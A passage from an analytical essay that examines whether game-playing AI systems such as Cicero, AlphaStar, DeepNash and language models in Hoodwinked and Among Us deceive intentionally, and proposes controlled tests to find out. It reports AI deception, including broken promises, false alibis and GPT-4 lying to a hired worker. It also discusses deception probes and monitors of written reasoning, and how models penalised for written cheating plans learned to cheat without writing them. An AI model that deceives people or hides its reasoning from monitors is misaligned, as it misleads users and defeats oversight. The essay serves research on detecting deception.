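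Park and colleagues' argument from the order of the messages works only if Cicero still had its plan with Germany when it wrote to England. If a person had written these messages, we would hardly doubt that he was lying, because people usually stick to a plan until something gives them a reason to reconsider. But Cicero recalculates its plan after every message and gives very little weight to what it has already said. It could have planned to attack England, switched to supporting England when England wrote, and switched back a minute later.

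Cicero is unlikely to have changed its plan twice in quick succession, but the way it ran makes something similar more likely. Each round of negotiation lasted only five minutes, so the researchers ran each conversation on a separate machine to keep up. The part of Cicero writing to England worked independently of the part writing to Germany, and only messages from England could interrupt it. Brown and colleagues note that this made messages slightly out of date with respect to the other conversations. The two parts could also have settled on different plans for the same turn, so the promise to England might have matched the plan in one part of Cicero while another part was arranging the attack.

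The promise is hard to compare with a plan because it was conditional. A plan is a list of orders, such as a fleet supporting another fleet, and can't include the condition "if anyone invades". Cicero might have planned to support England's fleet, in which case the promise was sincere to that extent. Or it might have planned to do something else with its units, and the language model might have offered help because human players often make such offers.

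Cicero's remark to Germany that England thought he had Cicero's support looks like the best evidence of deception. It shows that Cicero could use what it had told England when writing to Germany. The planner also predicted each player's moves from that player's own conversation with Cicero, so its prediction for England allowed for England's ignorance of the deal with Germany. Cicero therefore represented the consequences of a false belief, though not necessarily the belief itself. But the remark doesn't show why Cicero made the promise, because it came after the promise and a human plotter might well have written the same thing.

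### Broken truces and a made-up excuse

Park and colleagues' examples of betrayal are easier to explain as changes of plan. In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, then soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. Little in Cicero's planning favours keeping such agreements, because the planner models how a message affects players' moves only in the current turn and doesn't account for what a betrayal might do to the relationship later.

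Many truces also concern later turns, for which Cicero hardly has a plan. The planner works out only the current turn's moves, and a model that imitates people fills in the next few turns. When Cicero agreed to leave an area alone for several turns, it had not worked out whether doing so was in its interest. It had not decided whether to keep or break the truce, so saying that it later changed its mind overstates how much it had decided.

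When Russia asked Cicero why it had attacked, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to take the guaranteed gains in Turkey and then attack Austria, which would make its own attack a pre-emptive strike. This explanation might be true, since Cicero's planner does predict other players' moves. A record of those predictions would show the probability it assigned to a Russian attack. The reply alone is weak evidence, because the language model generated it by imitating what people say. Brown and colleagues found that the model was poor at explaining the reasons for a complicated set of moves, and trained a filter to catch bad explanations.

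The message about the girlfriend, which Cicero sent after a ten-minute outage, broke no promise, and imitation explains it better than a changed plan, a choice based on the message's value, or a premeditated lie. Brown and colleagues report that the language model tended to invent facts about its personal life because human players often mention theirs. They blocked about 100 words and phrases that tended to come up in such messages, but this message got through. The value filter could hardly have selected it for making Cicero seem human, since the filter predicts responses from games between people, who had little reason to suspect one another of being programs. Nothing in the design suggests that the planner had information about the outage or a goal of hiding it.

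### How to tell the explanations apart

We can't tell from the transcripts alone which explanation of the messages to England is right. Meta has published the games that Cicero played, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. The games can show whether Cicero made a promise before or after an agreement with someone else, and whether it kept the promise. We would also need the plan that the language model received with each message. If that plan had Cicero supporting England when it made the promise, then Cicero, or at least the part of it writing to England, was sincere and the plan changed later. If Cicero was already planning to help the attack, the message contradicted the plan, and we should ask why Cicero sent it.

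Suppose Cicero plans to attack England, and eight candidate messages have passed the other filters. To find out whether Cicero chooses a promise for its effect, we could alter the value filter so that it predicts the same moves from England whatever Cicero writes. Ward and colleagues' definition calls for this kind of guarantee.

| Candidate messages | Number | Cicero's expected score | Chance of sending one, value filter on | Chance with England's moves guaranteed |
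|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint at the attack | 3 | 0.20 | 0% | 37.5% |
| Talk about something else | 4 | 0.22 | 80% | 50% |
| Falsely promise support | 1 | 0.25 | 20% | 12.5% |

The filter discards the three hints, which raises the chance of a false promise from one in eight to one in five. If England's moves were guaranteed, the messages would all be worth the same, so the filter would discard nothing and the chance would stay at one in eight. The filter therefore selects messages for their effect on England, and by Ward and colleagues' definition Cicero intends that effect. If England also believed the promise, this would count as intentional deception under the definition Sahbane and colleagues use.

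In this invented example, though, most of the chance of a false promise comes from the language model, which generated one before the filter evaluated any consequences. The filter's main effect is to make Cicero change the subject. It picks at random from the five candidates that remain, so it can't choose the best of the original eight, let alone search for the most profitable lie.

The promise was premeditated only if Cicero agreed to attack partly because it expected to fool England later. We could test this by blocking Cicero's further messages to England and rerunning its planner. A human plotter who needed England's trust might call off the attack. Cicero's planner would make the same choice as before, because it takes account of the conversation so far but not the messages Cicero might send next. This design gives Cicero no way to plan a fake alliance in advance so that its victim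 would be undefended, which is what Park and colleagues say it did. Their weaker claim, that Cicero never intended to keep the promise, could still be true if Cicero was planning to help the attack when it made the promise.

Suppose we switched off the value filter, so that only the planner responded to the value of winning. Cicero would still break agreements when it found a better plan. It might still make false promises, but only because the language model had failed to follow the plan or had imitated people too well. We could no longer say that Cicero chose the wording because of how England would respond.

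But Cicero would still choose what to ask for. Suppose it plans to attack London, and England might plausibly keep a fleet there or send it to Norway. Cicero expects to score 0.25 if the fleet leaves and 0.18 if it stays, so it suggests moving the fleet to Norway. It would have no reason to prefer this suggestion if the fleet were certain to leave anyway, so it intends the fleet to leave. England may take the suggestion as friendly advice and wrongly conclude that London is safe. Although Cicero hasn't lied or broken a promise, this is a stronger candidate for intentional deception than the exchange in game 438141, because the planner chose the suggestion for its effect on England's move.

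We could also test how far the pursuit of points explains the broken truces by raising the weight on the conversation from 0.003 to 0.03, which wouldn't require retraining. Cicero would then need to gain about 0.07, almost half an average player's score, before breaking an agreement that people would be ten times as likely to keep as to break. If most of the betrayals disappeared, small gains had been causing them. Penalising broken promises through the reward objective would be harder, because the agents in self-play made no promises. In a causal model of Cicero, arrows run from the reward objective to the planner and the value filter, but not to the language model.

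### How often did Cicero break its word?

Park and colleagues picked out striking cases, which can't show how common such cases were. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured this in 24 new games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining places. The people knew they were playing against a program. They marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as true or false. Cicero won 20 of the games.

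Wongkamjan and colleagues also trained software to extract promised moves from messages and compare them with the orders that players finally gave.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments detected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.57% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

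By this measure, Cicero deceived people about half as often per message as they deceived one another. But the players thought that 14.4% of Cicero's messages to them were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They weren't good judges, since they caught only five of the lies that people told one another.

Cicero broke fewer promises per message partly because it wrote more messages. The games had 99 seats for Cicero and 69 for people, and the software found about 1.3 broken commitments per Cicero seat and 1.4 per human seat. Adding small talk lowers a player's rate of broken promises per message without making the player more reliable. Only 51% of the cases the software flagged were real, and it found 71% of the real cases. It could detect a promise to make a particular move, but not a false offer of a general alliance, so it would have missed some of the betrayals that interest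 Park and colleagues.

These figures don't distinguish a lie from a change of plan. Wongkamjan and colleagues count a promise as broken even if the player meant it at the time, because it still misled the person who relied on it. People labelled their own deliberate lies, marking 273 messages to Cicero and 45 to other people, out of 7,395 messages in all. Cicero didn't label its messages this way, but the researchers recorded its initial plans in order to measure persuasion. Recording the plan behind every promise would show how many of Cicero's broken promises were false from the start.

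It is also unclear whether Cicero's messages did much to help it win. In another 180 games, Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of Cicero play one another. Some could talk normally, some could send only messages about moves, and others sent random messages from old games. The best form of communication added only 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, and the result was compatible with no benefit at all. Playing as France rather than Russia added 2.8. People may respond to messages differently from copies of Cicero, but this result makes it harder to accept Park and colleagues' statement that repeated deception helped Cicero to its overwhelming victory. A poker program's bluffs survive training because they win chips, but there is no comparable evidence that Cicero's lies helped it win.

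### When would a lie pay?

Cicero's estimates of expected score can help show when someone has a motive to deceive. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses them to look for proposals that are too good to be true. For example, France could promise to support England if England moves its fleet, then attack instead.

| Situation | Expected score |
|---|---|
| England moves the fleet and France keeps its promise | England 0.20 |
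| England follows its own plan and France keeps its promise | England 0.15 |
| England moves the fleet and France attacks | England 0.10, France 0.25 |
| England follows its own plan and France attacks | France 0.18 |

The proposal looks attractive because England would gain 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05 by accepting an honest offer, which the researchers call the bait. If France broke its promise, England would lose 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10, the switch. If France attacked, England's acceptance would gain France 0.25 − 0.18 = 0.07, the edge. These figures are invented, but the researchers calculate all three quantities for real proposals and give them to a classifier with the message text.

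The method was tested on 1,000 messages between people, 80 of which were lies. It flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. It missed the other 61 lies, often because they didn't propose specific moves. A language model that judged the messages directly found 55% of the lies, but fewer than one in ten of the messages it flagged were lies. On a larger collection of games that included Cicero, human reviewers agreed with 73% of the new method's warnings.

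A large edge means that France would profit from England's mistake, but not that France made the proposal for that reason. In one case, the method wrongly flagged Germany as lying to Russia because Germany could have gained by betraying Russia, although it kept its word. The estimates are also only a guess at how a human player values his options, whereas Cicero's own planner uses them, so calculating the edge for Cicero's proposals would be more informative. Combined with a record of Cicero's plans, the edge could show whether Cicero already planned to attack when it made an offer and how much it expected to gain if the other player accepted.

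### Agents that learned to break agreements

Cicero is a difficult test case because its planner pursues points while its language model imitates people. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues studied a simpler case in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022), from which Wongkamjan and colleagues took the idea of a broken commitment. Their agents agreed on particular moves instead of chatting in English. Some learned when to deviate from an agreement, and others punished those that did. Because these agreements specify moves, it is clear when an agent has broken one, and the agent can't have copied a friendly phrase from a human player.

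An agent can learn when to break agreements without making them in bad faith. It may enter an agreement because it is useful and break it only when something better comes up. We can test for bad faith by asking whether the agent would still have agreed if it had been unable to break its word. In the two invented deals below, a sanction reduces the agent's payoff by 0.10.

| Deal | No agreement | Agree and keep it | Agree and break it | Break it and suffer the sanction |
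|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Harmful | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

Without sanctions, an agent that maximises its score makes both deals and breaks both. If it had to keep its word, it would still make the useful deal, which is worth 0.20 compared with 0.15 for no agreement, but it would refuse the harmful one, which is worth 0.12. So it makes the harmful deal in order to break it. If the other player were certain to make the agreed moves anyway, the agent could attack without promising anything and still score 0.24. The agent therefore intends its promise to bring about the other player's moves, and that player makes them because it wrongly expects the agent to keep its word.

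Under sanctions, breaking a deal is worth 0.14, so the agent now keeps the useful deal and refuses the harmful one. This connects the agent's decisions to reward much more clearly than in Cicero's case, where the reward objective didn't directly influence the language model. As with the feint, though, a frozen policy that couldn't detect the sanctions would keep making harmful deals and breaking them at a loss.

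When Cicero's planner helps produce a promise, it calculates the best moves for the current turn, then recalculates them after the next message. It doesn't calculate what keeping or breaking the promise would be worth, or whether promising nothing would be better, so it never makes the comparison that would show bad faith.

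## Do feints in StarCraft, Stratego and social-deduction games show intent?

AlphaStar has no planner like Cicero's and no search like Pluribus's. Its neural network turns observations directly into actions, so there is no explicit calculation we can check to see whether a feint scored well because of how the opponent would react. We have to infer a feint's purpose from how AlphaStar learned and how it plays. But first we need to ask how good the evidence is that it feinted.

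### The source of the AlphaStar claim

StarCraft II players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, but see only the parts of the map near their own units. This limited view, called the "fog of war", makes feints possible. Park and colleagues write that AlphaStar's "game data demonstrate" that it learned to feint, and the survey led from Peking University also uses AlphaStar as its example of feinting. But Park and colleagues cite a news article for the feint, rather than an analysis of game data. Kelsey Piper's *StarCraft is a deep, complicated war strategy game* (Vox, 2019) reported on a live-streamed demonstration and noted that AlphaStar won all but one of its games.

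Piper's article came out on 24 January 2019, the day of the demonstration. Piper could describe a troop movement that looked like a feint, but could hardly have tested by then whether AlphaStar made it for its effect on the opponent. DeepMind's announcement that day, *AlphaStar* (2019), describes several strategies that emerged in training, including early rushes, building extra workers, and sacrificing two flying units to disrupt the opponent's economy. It doesn't mention a feint. DeepMind released replays of 11 games, so readers can check them for one.

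The preprint of the survey adds that such deception helped AlphaStar defeat 99.8% of active human players. That figure comes from a later version of the program, which DeepMind described in *Nature* that autumn. DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post (October 2019) called the January program "a preliminary version". The January agents played only one of the game's three races, against that same race, on one map. So even if one of them did feint, the later program's record is not evidence that feinting won games.

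The January program was also a group of agents rather than a single player. DeepMind trained a league of agents against one another and drew the agents for its matches from the best mixture of them. Some had to beat one particular rival, and others had to win while building more of a certain unit. An agent might therefore have sent troops somewhere because of its own training objective, which was not always simply to win.

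The best-documented diversion from the demonstration came from a human, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional who had lost five games to AlphaStar in December. This time he played a prototype that had trained for only seven days. According to the games magazine The Escapist, AlphaStar was marching a huge army towards his base when he flew a couple of units into AlphaStar's base, and the whole army turned back to deal with them. He flew them away, waited for the army to leave again, then returned, and he went on to win the game.

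A player that falls for a diversion may still be able to create one. But The Escapist also reports that AlphaStar tended to keep its units together, so it is less likely to have often sent a small force away as a distraction. It could still have feinted by marching its whole army one way and then turning.

It is also unclear how much AlphaStar's wins depended on strategy. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, reports that many observers attributed them to superhuman speed and accuracy, and thinks this is mostly right. DeepMind disagreed, noting that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions a minute to Komincz's 390. It later added that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either professional's. If the observers are right, feints may have contributed little to the victories that training rewarded.

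### Copied from people or learned by winning?

Even if the replays contain a convincing feint, AlphaStar could have copied it. Before any reinforcement learning, its network learned to imitate human players from recordings of their games, and human players feint. A copied feint would look the same as one AlphaStar had discovered. Komincz remarked on AlphaStar's "very human style of gameplay", which is what we would expect from a program that started by copying people.

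The *Nature* paper, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, gives a reason for starting with imitation. StarCraft has so many strategies and counterstrategies that simple self-play can't be relied on to discover new ones, and those it does discover may not work against people. Reinforcement learning also penalized the later agents for moving too far from the imitation policy. The agents could therefore keep human habits that didn't help them win, as long as those habits didn't lose them too many games.

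A poker program that began by playing at random did not copy its bluffs from human players. To find out whether AlphaStar copied its feints from human games or learned them by playing to win, we would need to compare agents at different stages of training. The figures below are invented.

| Training | Games with a diversion |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 10% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning against opponents who react to diversions | 25% |
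| Imitation, then reinforcement learning against opponents who ignore diversions | 10% |

If the second figure were also 10%, imitation would be enough to explain the diversions. A rise to 25% would show that reinforcement learning had encouraged them, but perhaps only because the troops also scouted or captured something useful. The third agent's result rules this out, because its troops could scout just as well and it still made no more diversions than the imitator, so the increase must have come from the opponents' reactions. DeepMind's published experiments measure the agents' strength and do not include such a comparison.

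A result like this would show what training had selected for, but not whether the finished agent intends its feints, because its policy is frozen when it plays. To apply the behavioural test to the agent itself, we have to guarantee the feint's outcome in a way the agent can detect, which is difficult because of the fog of war. If an experimenter moved the enemy army to the north while AlphaStar couldn't see it, AlphaStar would have no reason to change its play.

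An experimenter could stop a game just before AlphaStar sends troops north as a diversion, and let it see that the enemy army had already gone north and couldn't return in time to stop the main attack. If AlphaStar then sent no troops north, that would be some evidence that it had meant to draw the army away. But it might also send none because the strange position confused it, so the experiment would need a control in which AlphaStar saw something equally unusual that had no bearing on the feint, such as the enemy's workers lined up in an odd pattern.

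Passing this test would still not show that AlphaStar had weighed alternatives. DeepMind writes that after every frame, the network predicts the expected sequence of actions for the rest of the game. But predicting what it will do is different from working out what would happen if it did something else.

In the discussion of *AlphaStar impressive for RL progress not for AGI progress*, a post on the forum LessWrong, people disagreed about whether a network without search can reason about causes. One side argued that reinforcement learning could produce only a program that acts as if it had reasoned this way, after using a lot of resources to eliminate bad strategies. A commenter replied that causal reasoning is just another kind of computation, which training could eventually find, and that DeepMind's Go program played extremely well even with its search switched off.

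AlphaStar has no separate search procedure, but that doesn't settle what its network computes. Its good play doesn't settle the question either, since a large collection of learned responses could also produce it. When a program has a search procedure, we at least know where it compares moves. Researchers would have to find any such comparison inside AlphaStar's network, or infer it from a wide range of experiments.

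Other researchers have deliberately built feints into game-playing agents. Liu and Peng (2024), in *Feint Behaviors and Strategies*, define feints by their effects over time, across space and on several players at once, and give agents a way to carry them out. Their agents earned much higher rewards as a result. AlphaStar's designers did not build in feints, so any feints it made came from copying human players, from training on reward, or from both.

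### Bluffing with hidden pieces in Stratego

One of these explanations can't apply to the Stratego program DeepNash, because it learned without any human games. In Stratego, each player has 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Players can't see an enemy piece's rank until it fights. A higher-ranking piece normally beats a lower-ranking one, but the low-ranking Spy can capture the Marshal, the highest-ranking piece, if the Spy attacks first.

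*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, an agent trained entirely by self-play. It won 84% of its games against expert players on an online platform. Like AlphaStar, it chose its moves without searching ahead.

In one of those games, DeepNash used a Scout, one of the weakest pieces, to chase a piece it had identified as a strong one, ranked 8. The human player concluded from the chase that the Scout was a Marshal, and brought out his Spy to ambush it. The Scout captured the Spy. DeepNash had risked almost nothing and removed the one piece that could threaten its real Marshal.

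This is a more persuasive example than the StarCraft feint, because the chase makes little sense unless the opponent is mistaken about the Scout. An opponent who knew what it was would have captured it. We can also test this example without search or retraining. DeepNash's input includes a record of what each side has revealed, so we can give it the same position, except that the opponent has already seen the Scout. If DeepNash now keeps the Scout away from the stronger piece, the chase depended on the opponent not knowing the Scout's rank.

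To test what the chase was for, we could also tell DeepNash that the opponent had already lost the Spy, so that this gain was guaranteed. If DeepNash stopped chasing, drawing out the Spy would have been a reason for the move. If it continued, it might still have been chasing to drive the stronger piece away, which also depends on the opponent's mistake. As with the bomber who wanted two deaths, we might have to guarantee both results before DeepNash had no reason to chase. But removing the Spy also makes the real Marshal safer, which could change DeepNash's play for reasons unrelated to the Scout.

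I expect a strong Stratego program to pass the first test, because one that kept chasing with a Scout the opponent could recognise would often lose it. Passing would show that the program's policy distinguishes between what the opponent has and hasn't seen, but not that DeepNash had represented this player's mistaken belief that the Scout was a Marshal. The policy could have learned that hidden pieces are good for chasing without learning why.

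A later Stratego program, Ataraxos, does search during play. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota et al., 2025) reports that it plays at a vastly superhuman level. Search makes its bluffs easier to investigate, because an experimenter can change how the simulated opponent responds and see whether the program still prefers the bluff.

| Program | Learned from human games | Searches during play |
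|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | Yes, then reinforcement learning | No |
| DeepNash | No | No |
| Ataraxos | No | Yes |

A Stratego program that uses search has to consider where the opponent's pieces might be. To bluff in order to make the opponent err, it must also consider what the opponent doesn't know, as the poker program Pluribus does by simulating opponents who can't see its cards. An investigator should check whether a searching program does this before concluding that it aims to deceive.

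### Language models that play the killer

In social-deduction games such as Werewolf, Avalon and Among Us, a few players have a secret role and the others try to identify them. The secret players usually have to lie to win. Language models can play these games without special training, because a user can explain the rules and assign a role in the prompt. Such a model pursues an aim set in its prompt, whereas a poker program was shaped by rewards from the game itself.

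Park and colleagues describe experiments with Hoodwinked, a text game in which one player secretly tries to kill the others in a house. After each killing, the survivors discuss who did it and vote to banish someone. In one game, GPT-4 played the killer, Lena. When a witness accused Lena of killing another player, Bryce, GPT-4 replied that Lena had been in the bathroom the whole time and that the witness was framing her. The more advanced models typically committed more murders and were better at persuading the others not to banish them.

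GPT-4 was not trained to win Hoodwinked, so it did not learn to give a false alibi by being rewarded for winning the game. It had learned from a great deal of human writing, in which murderers often claim to have been somewhere else. The prompt made it the killer, which gave it two possible reasons to write a false alibi: the lie could help its character, Lena, survive the vote, and it is what a killer in a story would say.

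The survey's evidence about Werewolf is weaker. Park and colleagues conclude that current AI systems can lie successfully in the game, detect other people's lies and predict how players will respond, but they cite different systems for these abilities. Shibata and colleagues trained a player on records of human games, while Lai and colleagues trained software to classify human players' persuasive techniques and predict who would win. A program that recognises an accusation in a transcript may be unable to make one for a purpose, so these results don't show that any single system understands deception.

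In a larger experiment published in 2025, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had 18 language models play a text version of *Among Us*, a game in which impostors secretly kill the crew of a spaceship. They found that models trained with reinforcement learning were much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. *Contrastive representation learning for self-supervised deception detection in edge LLMs* cites this result as a reason to develop specialised monitoring.

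Developers had used reinforcement learning to make these models better at tasks such as reasoning, not to make them win Among Us. The finding is therefore about how such training affects a model's general abilities, and it doesn't show that rewarding wins in the game taught the models to lie.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also looked for signs of deception inside models. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activity when a prompt told it to be honest or dishonest, then applied the probes to the game. The probes had an AUROC above 0.95, which means that a randomly chosen deceptive statement would score higher for deception than a randomly chosen honest one more than 95% of the time.

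This is good evidence that the models process their lies differently from their honest statements, which is hard to explain if the lies are errors. It is weaker evidence that they intend to deceive. An actor playing a guilty man who says "I am innocent" knows the line is false, but he isn't trying to deceive the audience. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also found two internal features that identified deception well, but adjusting them didn't make the model lie less, so these features may accompany lies without producing them.

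Park and colleagues also report an experiment in which Zou, Phan and colleagues found a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponded to truthfulness. When the researchers pushed the activity the other way, a model asked for a fact about the world said that the highest mountain was in the United States rather than the Himalayas. Park and colleagues take this to show that AI systems can purposefully say things they know to be false. The model may well have represented the truth about Everest. But it gained nothing by misplacing the mountain and did so because the researchers had adjusted it, so there is no sign that it was using the falsehood to achieve anything.

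A language model that learns from playing the game is a closer parallel to poker. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained crew members in a simplified Among Us. A model learned to listen by predicting who the impostor was, and to speak by earning a reward when its messages changed other players' beliefs about the impostor's identity. Crews trained this way won about twice as often as those trained with standard reinforcement learning.

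These crew members earned rewards for helping one another find the truth, so this is not deception. But the experiment shows how to measure a player's belief and include it in the reward objective, which never happens in poker. An impostor could be rewarded instead for making crew members suspect the wrong person, which would be deceptive reinforcement learning. If an impostor were rewarded only for winning, we would still have to show that it misled the crew because their mistakes helped it win.

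### Does a written plan to lie show intent?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they reply. If the model playing Lena writes "I will tell him I am innocent" and then does so, there are good reasons to read the sentence as a statement of intent. The model writes the plan before it lies, whereas Cicero explained an attack to Russia only after making it. The model also reads its own reasoning when it produces the reply, so the plan can affect what it says. And a plan such as "if they believe I was in the bathroom, they won't vote for me" explicitly connects a false belief to a goal, a connection that is hard to find in AlphaStar.

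Reading such plans also helps detect cheating. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used one language model to check another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught more cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning than when it saw only its actions, so the reasoning must have had something to do with what the model went on to do.

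Written reasoning can still misrepresent what led to an answer. Park and colleagues describe experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which a language model saw multiple-choice questions whose right answer was always (a). On the next question, it produced elaborate arguments for (a) without mentioning the pattern. In another experiment, the model had to say which of two people was probably committing a crime. It explained its choice by citing details of their behaviour, but swapping their races could change its answer.

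Newer models trained to reason at length have the same problem. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested two of them by slipping hints into questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

These experiments mostly reveal omissions, so they are a strong reason not to conclude that a model has no deceptive aim just because its reasoning doesn't mention one. Baker and colleagues also found that a model penalised for writing down plans to cheat learned to cheat without writing them down. The reasoning therefore becomes less reliable evidence if the reward objective covers it as well as the result.

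A model's written plan to lie doesn't necessarily warrant equal scepticism, but it raises a different problem. A model playing a murderer may write the murderer's thoughts and alibi simply because both belong in the story. The plan and the lie would then match, even though neither depended on whether the lie would work.

We can investigate this by changing one thing at a time. Suppose researchers take the scene in which the witness accuses Lena and replay it 100 times in each of four conditions. These results are invented.

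| Change to the scene | Replies that deny the murder |
|---|---|
| None | 90 |
| Lena learns that dinner will be late | 88 |
| Lena learns that nobody can banish her, whatever they believe | 30 |
| Researchers replace the plan to lie with a plan to confess | 12 |

The dinner announcement is a control, and shows that extra news alone makes little difference. Guaranteeing Lena's safety removes 60 of the 90 denials, so the model usually denied the murder to survive the vote. The other 30 may come from the role or from some other advantage of seeming innocent.

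Replacing the plan shows that the model uses what it has written, but this alone is weak evidence of intent, because a model might follow any plan it is given. We should also check whether the model writes a different plan when it is told that Lena is safe. If it then stops both planning to lie and lying, and its replies follow its plans, its written reasoning plays roughly the same role as a person's intention.

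### Lessons from research on apes

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) think that research on AI deception often falls short of this standard. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, they compare studies of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers didn't want, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The best-known ape was Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who learned sign language. Herbert Terrace, who led the project, at first thought Nim was making sentences, but when he studied the videos, he found that Nim was largely responding to his teachers' prompts.

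Summerfield and colleagues argue that the ape researchers attributed human traits to apes too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were looking for, and that research on scheming has the same faults. They want researchers to use proper control conditions, state their hypotheses clearly and be careful with words that imply a mind.

The AlphaStar feint is a good example of what worries Park and colleagues, though their concern is scheming, not StarCraft. The evidence for it is a news report, with no count of how often AlphaStar made such movements and no control for imitation. In another of their examples, GPT-4 hired an online worker to solve a CAPTCHA and, when he asked whether it was a robot, claimed to have a vision impairment. Park and colleagues present this as strategic deception. They acknowledge that a human evaluator gave GPT-4 hints when it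 got stuck, but add that nobody suggested it should lie. That makes the case stronger than Nim's, but it is still a single story, and we don't know what GPT-4 would have said if the worker had been certain to help a robot.

Park and colleagues replied in advance that debates about definitions will be little comfort if AI systems systematically mislead people. That is a good reason not to ignore deceptive behaviour until philosophers agree about intention. But we still need controls to find out whether the behaviour is systematic, and the reply doesn't justify saying that a system lied purposefully, which is a claim about more than behaviour.

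A better reply is that language models are much easier to study than chimpanzees. Nobody could replay Nim's lessons a thousand times with one gesture removed, or edit his thoughts partway through, but researchers can do something close to both with a language model. The Among Us experiments already compare many models and examine their internal activity, so they are much more than a collection of anecdotes. However, they mostly lack a condition in which the impostor would gain nothing by lying.

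Defenders of the research can also point out that one well-documented example in which nobody prompted a model to lie is enough to show that it can write a plan to deceive someone and carry it out. Summerfield and colleagues' criticism is stronger against claims about why or how often models deceive. A game that instructs the model to play a murderer is poorly suited to finding unprompted deception, but it can help test whether the model lies for a reason, because the experimenter can change what Lena stands to lose with a single sentence.
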